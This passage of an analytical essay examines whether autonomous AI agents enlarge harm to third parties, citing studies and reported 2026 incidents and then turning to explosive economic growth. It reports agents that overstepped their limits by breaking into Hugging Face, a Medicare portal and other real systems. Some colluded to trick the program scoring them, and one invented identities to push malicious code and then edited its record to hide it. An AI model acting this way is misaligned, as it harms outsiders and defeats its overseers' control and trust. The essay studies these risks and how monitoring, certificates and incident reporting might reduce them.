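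Benefits to outsiders multiply in the same way. The next table adds an external benefit to every harmless action in the example and shows the net effect on outsiders.

| External benefit per harmless action | Net monthly effect before | Net monthly effect after |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | +$490 | +$94,900 |
| $0.10 | −$401 | +$4,990 |
| $0.01 | −$490 | −$4,001 |

External harm rises tenfold in every row, but outsiders may gain or lose overall. If only the number of actions had changed, every net effect would have grown a hundredfold and kept its sign. The argument that autonomy amplifies external effects therefore doesn't show whether greater autonomy is good or bad for society. A positive total can also be unfair, since the people who gain may not be the people who are harmed.

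Those who make the argument accept that benefits will grow too. Bengio and colleagues think that AI could help cure diseases and protect ecosystems if people manage it carefully. Mitchell and colleagues expect more autonomy to make agents more helpful and, if the agents are accurate, more efficient. But they object to full autonomy, for which they find no clear benefit, and prefer agents that leave people some control. In support, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 approaching Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

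This argument for human review is strong where a single mistake could be catastrophic, but weaker for routine work, where the burden of review may outweigh the harm it prevents. Feng and colleagues also think that level 5 agents may be justified in a closed environment, where they cannot affect the outside world.

### Stakes and defences

The stakes premise is plausible because people give more important work to systems that can do it. Abilities such as hacking also make a system more dangerous in the wrong hands. But a more capable agent may notice its mistakes sooner or make less serious ones. When agents broke the rules in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, most violations were of low or moderate severity. But these agents had the powers of an airline's customer-service staff, so the results are weak evidence of how much harm an agent could do with access to other organisations' computers.

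AI also strengthens defenders. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a month to break into a group of companies, which block 90% of them, so 10 succeed. If AI lets the attackers make 1,000 attempts but also helps the companies block 99%, 10 still succeed. The stakes premise would then hold for each attacker's abilities but not for the harm they cause.

Bengio and colleagues want more research on such defences, but they expect AI systems eventually to get around the ones people make. They think developers must learn to make AI safe before anyone can rely on it for protection. Defences also have to reach the people at risk. A volunteer who maintains a small software project may get them long after attackers have the same technology, and a tool that blocks intruders won't help her against an agent that harasses her through ordinary messages.

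### How much autonomy deployers allow

The delegation premise is partly true by definition. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) points out that an agent can gain autonomy only if people direct or oversee it less often or less strictly. The definition doesn't settle how much autonomy companies will allow, or how much harm the lost oversight would have prevented.

Oversight sometimes prevents very little. Feng and colleagues warn that people whose only job is to approve an agent's actions may stop paying attention and approve whatever they see. A level 4 agent would then be almost as risky as a level 5 agent. Greater reliability may make this worse because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, people are more likely to misplace their trust in a system that is usually right. Human involvement can even do damage when the information is too complex for the user to follow,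 because the user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. In that case, removing the user would reduce the harmful share.

Companies may also limit autonomy on their own. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues reported that technology companies had held back agents that could make purchases autonomously, because these could drain a customer's bank account. Chan, Salganik and colleagues consider the related objection that companies won't adopt agents that fail too often. They reply that the risk of failure is outweighed by hype, heavy investment and the money a company saves by needing fewer people. As evidence, they note that companies have repeatedly deployed AI systems, seen them fail and deployed more.

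The example of purchases suggests that companies restrain themselves most where their customers would bear the harm. A company whose agent empties its customers' accounts will soon lose those customers, but it has much less to lose from an agent that harms strangers. Suppose a reviewer costs a company $10,000 a month and prevents $15,000 of harm, of which only $3,000 would fall on the company. Dismissing the reviewer saves the company a net $7,000 a month and causes $12,000 of harm to others.

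The amount of harm to strangers varies between uses, however. The most common violation in Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tests was an incorrect charge or refund. An excessive refund costs the company that deployed the agent, while an overcharged customer can complain. The spillover premise is more convincing for agents that act on the open internet, where their victims may have no contract with anyone involved.

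Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would limit an agent's autonomy without relying on the developer's own incentives. An independent body would test the agent and set the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. If the developer added a tool that could alter databases, for example, it would have to renew the certificate. Certificates would restrict delegation directly, but a limit of level 4, where the agent asks the user for approval, would achieve little if users approved every request.

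### Whether reliability keeps up

The lag premise is the hardest to judge, because it depends on how fast reliability improves relative to how fast everything else grows. To measure reliability, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions, simulated faults in the agents' tools and changed the format of the data.

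Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on GAIA. One persistent weakness was consistency, which they measure for each task as

(2p − 1)<sup>2</sup>

where p is the fraction of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that always succeeds at 60% of the tasks and always fails at the rest has an average consistency of 1. An agent that has a 60% chance of success at every task scores only 0.04. Both are right 60% of the time, but a company can learn which tasks to keep away from the consistent agent, whereas the inconsistent one might fail at anything.

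The overall score excludes safety, the measure closest to the harmful share. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare disasters. The newest models did much better on safety than older ones and were markedly less likely to break rules such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. Each company's most capable models obeyed the rules best. This is evidence against the lag premise, at least in customer service.

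This evidence is limited because an AI judge decided what counted as a violation and the tests did not include deliberate attacks. The sample is also too small to detect rare failures. Running 26 tasks five times gives 130 runs. Even if those runs were independent and an agent broke no rules in any of them, its true violation rate could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. That is more than twenty times the 0.1% harmful share in the worked example. For comparison, the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

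Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfectly capable agent would never fail, but note that current models are far from perfect. This is their reply to the common objection that agents will become reliable simply by becoming more capable. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if nobody checks its work. AI coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers could review their suggestions, so their success is weak evidence that similar agents would be safe without review.

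Bengio and colleagues were more pessimistic about safeguards. They noted that larger models become more robust in some ways but not in others, and that more capable systems are better at producing convincing false answers that are harder for people to catch. They wrote this before the release of any of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested. The fall in violations since then suggests that developers can improve safety when they train for it, but companies publish too little about their training to confirm this.

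Rabanser and colleagues did not measure how many actions deployed agents take or how much harm those actions could do. If the share of actions that cause external harm halves each year while the number of actions triples, external harm grows by 50% a year, other things being equal. If that share instead falls tenfold each year, external harm falls by 70% a year. The lag premise may therefore hold for some uses of AI but not others, and there is no general reason to expect reliability to improve as fast as use grows.

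### Why effects become harder to predict

The effects of autonomous agents may be hard to foresee, unlike the noise from a data centre. That makes it difficult to set a tax, price insurance or prove that a company was careless. The formula doesn't capture this problem because it uses averages.

One cause is that people give agents goals without specifying how to reach them. This saves the user work, but instructions always leave something out. In the video game *CoastRunners*, a system trained to maximise its score never finished the race, because it could earn a high score by leaving the course and driving in circles forever. Chan, Salganik and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which larger models or longer training led to abrupt increases in such behaviour. A developer who had tested only a smaller model would not have expected it. Bengio and colleagues add that training data can never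 cover every situation, so a system may pursue the wrong goal in situations it was not trained on.

Agents also have more plans to choose from as they gain tools and work for longer. An agent with 10 possible actions at each of 5 steps has 100,000 possible plans, which a computer could check one by one. With 100 possible actions at each of 50 steps, there are 10<sup>100</sup>, far too many to check. This freedom also lets agents find better solutions than people do. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol after playing a move, the 37th of one game, that apparently made no sense to human observers. That surprise affected nobody outside the game, but an agent that can send emails, spend money and run code may surprise people who never agreed to be involved.

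Mitchell and colleagues point out that steps that each look safe can be harmful together. They also argue that agents that write their own code are especially unpredictable, because developers can no longer limit them by deciding which code they may use.

Greater capability could partly solve this problem by helping agents recognise when they are likely to fail, so that they can ask a person for help. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, newer models estimated their overall chances of success more accurately. On GAIA, however, the models did not become noticeably better at telling which particular tasks they had failed, and some of the newest did worse. A person would therefore still not know which results to check.

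#### Interacting agents

Testing one agent at a time can also miss effects that arise when many agents interact. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early language model, rewrite each of 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the article. The proportion of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to less than 60% by the eighth rewrite. At a constant rate, each rewrite would have lost only about 6% of the remaining facts, so someone who tested a single rewrite might have thought the system good enough. Newer models probably lose fewer facts, but the loss would still accumulate over successive rewrites.

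Malicious instructions can spread in a similar way. Hammond and colleagues describe a study in which one manipulated image could compromise a network of up to a million agents through their routine exchanges. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, for example, it would reach a million in 20 steps.

Many agents may also fail together because they run on the same few models. Suppose 100 companies each use an agent that has a 1% chance of a serious failure on a given day. The expected number of failures is one a day, whether or not they are independent. If they are independent, the chance that all 100 agents fail on the same day is practically zero, but if the agents share a model and a single flaw causes every failure, that chance is 1%. Outsiders may cope with one failure a day much more easily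 than with 100 at once.

Agents that react to one another can create feedback loops, as in the flash crash, and may do so too quickly for people to intervene. In mathematical models of agents that learn from each other, behaviour can become chaotic, meaning tiny differences at the start lead to very different results. In some of these models, chaos becomes the norm as the number of agents grows. But most of this work uses small, abstract games, and in early 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no such chaos among the most advanced AI systems. The case for chaos is therefore weaker than the case for accumulating errors and shared failures.

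Hammond and colleagues suggest using a greater variety of models, introducing updates gradually and enforcing pauses when a system's behaviour goes outside set limits. The temporary halt in trading during the flash crash was a pause of this kind. A stock exchange can impose one because all orders pass through it, but agents scattered across the internet have no common point where someone could stop them.

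## What autonomous systems have done to third parties

Automated systems acted without step-by-step human approval long before language models could use tools. Trading programs and driverless cars have affected outsiders for years. Trading programs harmed them in one famous market crash, while driverless cars appear to have benefited other road users. The record of AI agents is much shorter and consists largely of break-ins in 2026, most of them during tests or training at AI companies.

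### Trading programs and driverless cars

On 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describe what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Prosecutors later also blamed a trader in London who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel.

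Investors who had nothing to do with the original sale lost money. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier. The exchanges cancelled those trades but not the ones below the 60% cutoff, so someone who had sold at half the normal price bore the loss. Whoever bought the shares gained the same amount, so much of the damage was a transfer between strangers. Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m., and regulators soon introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares. The case supports the claim that autonomy can enlarge externalities, but it is weak evidence that capability does, since the selling program followed one simple rule.

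Driverless cars are evidence on the other side. Waymo's cars carry passengers on public roads with nobody at the wheel, among pedestrians and cyclists who have no agreement with the company. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles of this driving with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. It found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 85% fewer with a suspected serious injury.

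At these rates, driverless cars have 8% as many pedestrian-injury crashes per mile as human drivers. The total number of such crashes would rise only if people took more than 12.5 driverless miles for every human-driven mile they gave up. Reliability has therefore improved by far more than use is likely to grow, whereas the argument for larger external harm depends on use growing by more than reliability improves.

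The study has weaknesses. Waymo's own employees did the analysis, the human figures are estimates because many minor crashes go unreported, and the cars drive only where the company chooses. The mileage is also too small to compare deaths. American drivers average slightly more than one death per 100 million miles, so ordinary driving would average fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. But the difference in injuries is probably too large for these weaknesses to explain all of it.

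### The attack on Hugging Face

In tests of hacking ability that began on 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. OpenAI (2026) says it had made the models less likely to refuse such work to measure their full hacking ability.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks and wanted to trick the program that scored them. They attacked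 the company mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials for its services. The company found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public, and confirmed that the software it distributes was clean. Altered files could have harmed everyone who downloaded them. When the company published its disclosure on 16 July, it was still checking whether the intruders had reached partners' or customers' data.

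OpenAI later found that the agents had used accounts on four other services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read data in the remaining two. OpenAI found no evidence of wider effects on those services.

Contact between the agents made a large difference. The 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the agents OpenAI launched. But of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved several things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone. Someone who tested the agents one at a time would therefore have underestimated the danger, a problem Hammond and colleagues had warned about for groups of agents.

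The three investigators took no payment, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their report therefore leaves out earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say that, apart from omissions marked in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

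Hugging Face fixed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and improved its alerts. OpenAI shut down the research prototype and tightened controls on its research computers, which slowed its work somewhat. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also describes plans to monitor models' written reasoning and to handle incidents through one central process.

### Other break-ins and attempts

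OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude's task was to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional network. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor.

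| Model | Effect on outsiders | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials from a company and reached several hundred rows of its live data | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems within about an hour, then entered a security company's systems | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
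| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on contractors. It says the table's last column is consistent with newer models behaving better, but that three incidents are too few to be sure.

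The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise held in late July with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

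In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the change, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent messages and files to real people, some with harmful contents. AISI found no real-world harm, though it says some actions had limited effects and that in several cases only human vigilance prevented worse outcomes.

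In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. This doesn't fully explain the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the information they needed. AISI has since begun to restrict internet access in these tests, monitor them as they run and check that each task has a legitimate solution.

A break-in on 19 June is closer to ordinary use, because the agent's task was research and not hacking. An internal OpenAI agent looking into medical spending broke into an Australian portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted anything. But the agent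 lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so even this case does not directly show how customers' agents behave.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI emailed a public address for reporting security problems, and the agency's staff first saw the message a day and a half later.

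OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. It had also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

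The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) lists OpenAI's remedies, which include immediate notification and a review of tests going back to November 2025. OpenAI also began to monitor models in real time during training. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, this let it alert New South Wales within 48 hours to another hack. The Australian government set up a taskforce and began reviewing its own computer security. It is also considering compulsory reporting of such incidents.

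A case in Spain may prove more serious for individuals. In September, the country's data protection agency was investigating a report that an AI agent had logged in to a system, found a weakness and accessed personal data. Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, calls it a potential milestone for autonomous attacks, though the allegation remains unconfirmed.

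### Who paid

The victims did much of the cleanup. Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock, and the company hired outside specialists and replaced credentials. Its disclosure gives no figure for the cost. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, which gave many people a little extra work. If 100,000 users had each spent five minutes on this, together they would have lost over 8,000 hours.

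Safeguards on other companies' AI products added to the burden. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safety filters blocked their requests because the filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead used an openly available model to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which they say would usually take days. AI helped the defence, but only a company with the computers and skills to run such a model could have responded the same way.

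In Australia, public employees investigated the breach and secured the portal. After AISI's tests, GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, helped remove what the agents had left behind. The project's maintainer had to deal with a campaign of deception that nobody on the project had agreed to. These burdens were externalities to the extent that the organisations running the agents had ignored them beforehand.

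OpenAI has also lost money and time. In early October it was spending over $500,000 a day searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and its later pauses in training caused delays. These losses give the company a reason to be more careful, even though the money does not go to the victims. Nobody has published an estimate of the total harm, so it is unclear whether this incentive is large enough. Liability could strengthen it, and the Australian government is considering whether the Medicare breach broke the law.

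Sometimes the harm stays with the organisation that deployed the agent. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a coding assistant that sent a company's passwords to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. The account comes from NordLayer, a security vendor with an interest in publicising such risks. The company had a strong reason to prevent the leak because its own systems were in danger. Its failure to stop the leak sooner suggests that making deployers bear the losses is not enough if they don't notice what their agents are doing.

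### Benefits and costs passed to others

Incident reports leave out what outsiders gain from AI. Software is a good place to look for these gains because AI does much of the coding and many people use the results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

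Outsiders benefit from software by using it, so releases and downloads measure external benefit better than lines of code do. These measures are still imperfect, because a security fix can protect existing users without attracting new ones, and a program may take years to become popular. But judging by the figures, an estimate based on coding activity alone would probably greatly exaggerate the benefit to outsiders.

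Some of the extra code also creates work for other people. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that code output had doubled but that the burden on reviewers had grown. Suppose the maintainer of an open-source project receives 20 proposed changes a week and spends 15 minutes reviewing each one. If AI doubles the number of proposals, her reviewing time rises from five hours a week to ten. A company that employs both the programmers and the reviewers pays for the extra hours and can weigh them against the gain, but a volunteer reviewer does the extra work unpaid while the people who submit the code save time.

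OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts are a clearer example of a possible public good. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, so people need to confirm only that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. OpenAI warns that results without such proofs could contain errors, so other mathematicians will have to check those in full. At one week each, a hundred of them would take one mathematician about two years. The release is likely to have positive external effects overall if enough of the results are correct and useful, but nobody can know its value until people have checked and used them.

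Even the Hugging Face attack had a small external benefit. The agents found previously unknown flaws in a commercial software product. OpenAI reported them to the vendor, and fixing them would make the vendor's other customers safer. An authorised test could have found the same flaws without harming anyone.

### Measuring harm per action

Researchers can compare driverless cars with human drivers because they know how far each has driven. Almost all the published cases involving AI agents lack a comparable total. AISI and Anthropic are exceptions, because they counted all the runs they examined as well as the ones that went wrong.

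| Test | Runs | Runs with an incident | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude models | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |

AISI's combined share is 8%, about 1,900 times Anthropic's. Much of this gap probably comes from how they set up their tests and what they counted. AISI gave every agent internet access and counted unauthorised actions against outsiders, including failed ones. Anthropic counted actual break-ins among all runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. AISI reported no break-in of that kind, so its rate would be zero on Anthropic's measure.

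The runs are also not independent. Some of AISI's agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, and four of Anthropic's six cases involved the same exercise and the same company. The nine runs with Mythos 5 are therefore weaker evidence than nine unconnected failures. They are still evidence against a simple claim that newer models are safer, because none of the five other models took any such action.

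These rates are hard to apply to ordinary use because of the test conditions. Most of the agents had orders to hack something and lacked the usual filters, and some had impossible tasks. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did, which is plausible for hacking exercises but is the company's own assessment. The Medicare break-in shows that an agent can also harm outsiders during a task with no apparent connection to hacking.

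Public reports undercount incidents, since victims often don't know about them, and also distort their timing. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, has compiled 59 public cases from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), the median delay between the first harmful action and disclosure was 70 days. At that pace, a count would miss at least half of the incidents that began in the most recent ten weeks, so a rising trend could look like a fall. Incidents may also appear to surge when a company searches its old records and many past cases become public at once.

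The exact model and version were disclosed in only 12% of Manifold's cases, which makes it almost impossible to compare newer models with older ones. Larger figures are even harder to use. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches, but gives no source. After the companies' first disclosures in July, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two reports did not establish an industry pattern. With many more reports now available, the problem is clearly not confined to one laboratory, but the reports still don't show whether the risk per action is rising.

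To find out whether more capable and autonomous AI enlarges externalities, researchers would need data on how many actions agents take and how much they harm outsiders over several periods, since the number of harmful actions can rise even while the share of actions that cause harm falls. Records would also have to include the severity of each incident, the model version, the agent's tools and permissions, and whether a person had approved the action. Without those details, researchers could mistake a change in how people use agents for a change in the agents.

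Companies would have to examine a very large random sample with the same method each time. If one run in 23,500 leads to a break-in, as in Anthropic's review, a sample of 1,000 runs would miss the problem about 96% of the time. A 95% chance of finding at least one case would require about 70,000 independent runs. AI systems can help search samples of this size, but people would need to check how many incidents the AI systems miss.

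Outside researchers would also need access to this material. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to have complete transcripts, interview staff and be able to rerun the models involved. METR also wants them to search training data for similar behaviour, which could reveal how often it happened before anyone noticed. Chan and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider standard reports to governments and auditors on incidents involving AI systems used inside companies. Nearly all the incidents described here involved such systems, but similar records would be needed for customers' agents.

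Researchers also need to compare an agent's rate of harm with a person's, as in the Waymo study. A person compiling statistics on medical spending would hardly ever break into a government portal, so even one break-in per 100,000 such tasks might be worse than human performance. People make mistakes much more often when they review code or drive cars, so an agent doing that work could cause harm more than once per 100,000 tasks and still reduce the harm to others. Researchers would have to measure the benefits to outsiders in the same way for each kind of work, per task and relative to what a person would have achieved.

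## What a rapid acceleration would change outside the laboratories

AI research could run ten times faster without much changing for people outside the laboratories. They notice better AI only once someone uses it to design a drug, run a business or break into a computer, and each of these takes time. How quickly AI's external effects grew would depend on which other activities sped up along with the research.

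### The case for explosive growth

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. World output doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth, but in less than three years at 30%. Nothing like this has happened in the richest countries, where income per person has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. But Davidson points out that world economic growth has accelerated significantly over the past 10,000 years.

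*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) attributes the long acceleration to a feedback loop between population and technology. More people make more inventions, and an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. Better technology then feeds more people. Kremer's simplest model assumes that population always grew until income per person fell back to a fixed level, so better technology increased the population instead of making people richer. If everyone is equally likely to invent something, doubling the population doubles the growth rate of technology, and therefore of population.

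Kremer tested this with population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher. The table compares that rule with his data.

| Year | Population | Yearly growth under the rule | Actual yearly growth until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.47% | 0.58% |
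| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 2.33% | 1.81% |

The rule no longer holds. For a population of over eight billion, it predicts growth of more than 4% a year, but the actual rate is below 1%.

Kremer also used a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, so inventions could no longer spread between them. By 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, the larger the region, the more advanced its technology. The chance of four regions falling into that order at random is 1 in 24. That is suggestive but not strong evidence, because the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

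Kremer attributes the recent slowdown to rising incomes. Once technology improved too fast for population to keep up, people became richer, and richer families had fewer children. Output still pays for machines and research, but it no longer leads to more workers.

AI could restore this loop if machines could do people's work. Suppose $100 of machines produces $40 of output a year. After replacing worn-out machines, their owners spend $10 of that output on additional ones. If production needs no human workers, output grows by 10% a year, even without new ideas. An invention that doubles each machine's output would raise growth to 20% if owners reinvest the same share. Machines that also do research would keep producing such inventions, so growth would keep accelerating.

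Kremer's history supports the claim that growth can accelerate when output creates more of everything needed for further growth. But the case for explosive growth depends on machines being able to replace workers in every necessary job, which the history doesn't show.

### Weak links in the economy

The main economic objection is that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on tasks that are essential but hard to improve. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), and Charles Jones returned to these "weak links" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

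Imagine a town where 100 workers build houses. Each house takes one worker-year of planning and paperwork plus one worker-year of construction, so the town builds 50 houses a year. AI then makes the planners more productive, and those no longer needed become builders.

| Houses one planner can handle a year | Planners | Builders | Houses built a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
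| 10 | 9 | 91 | 91 |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Better planning can at most double output. After that, output grows only as fast as the builders' productivity. If they become 1% more productive each year, the town's economy grows by 1% a year, whatever happens to AI.

Like a bottleneck in AI research, the weak link limits how far output can rise, but not how fast it rises. If planning became ten times as productive within a year and workers could change jobs immediately, output would rise by 82% in that year, well above Davidson's threshold. Spread over ten years, the same gain would be about 6% a year. If robots learned to build houses, the limit would disappear. The 2017 paper allows for this too, since, as Cunningham and colleagues note, it derived conditions under which automation could produce explosive growth.

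*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015), an early draft of the economist William Nordhaus's work on the subject, divides an economy into information and everything else. If people readily replace other goods with information as it gets cheaper, information takes over their spending and total growth approaches the information sector's rapid pace. If they don't, most spending goes to the rest of the economy, which grows slowly, and total growth falls towards that slower rate. The same reasoning applies to firms that could replace labour and materials with computing.

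The cost of computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2012, by Nordhaus's estimate, but economic growth did not accelerate. This is good evidence that computing was not a close substitute for everything else. It is weaker evidence about AI, because earlier computers could not do most of the jobs that people did.

### What the economic statistics show

Nordhaus calls a sharp, AI-driven rise in economic growth an economic singularity. It need not be infinite, and it differs from an intelligence explosion because it concerns the economy and not AI itself. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the published version of his study, proposed six signs of its approach:

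- firms can easily substitute capital, such as machines and software, for labour
- productivity growth is rising
- capital's share of income is rising
- the amount of capital per unit of output is rising
- computing and software make up a growing share of capital
- official statistics miss a growing amount of productivity growth

He concluded that an economic singularity was not near. Futurism reports that in the earlier draft, only two of seven indicators pointed towards one. The trends in capital and computing were compatible with a singularity, but only after a century or more.

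The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates this exercise every month. In July 2026, six of its 12 indicators of the American economy were neutral, four showed mild evidence of a transformation and two showed strong evidence. Growth in output and productivity was close to normal. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

The two strong signals, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are weaker evidence than they sound because both were already rising before the recent advances in AI. The lab compares each series with its 2010 level, so a series can count as strong evidence just by continuing an old trend. An indicator counts as at least mild evidence if it falls in the top fifth of the range expected without a transformation, so even if nothing had changed, two or three of the 12 would qualify by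 chance on average. Six qualified, but several of them measure overlapping trends in software and computing.

Nordhaus's tests and the Stanford tracker are therefore good evidence that an economic singularity has not begun, but they are little help in predicting whether one will. A feedback loop still confined to a few laboratories would barely affect production statistics. Interest rates might rise earlier, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Rates were somewhat high in July, though still within the historical range.

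National accounts also omit many of AI's benefits. Measured output includes what people pay for a chatbot, but not any value they get beyond that price. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a time. The answers implied that users gain substantially more than the companies earn.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, describes a May 2025 debate between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kapoor argued that companies have to reorganise their work around a technology before they gain its full benefits. He and Narayanan also distinguish capability from power, arguing that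 a more capable system gains power over the world only if people and institutions give it access, which they can refuse to do.

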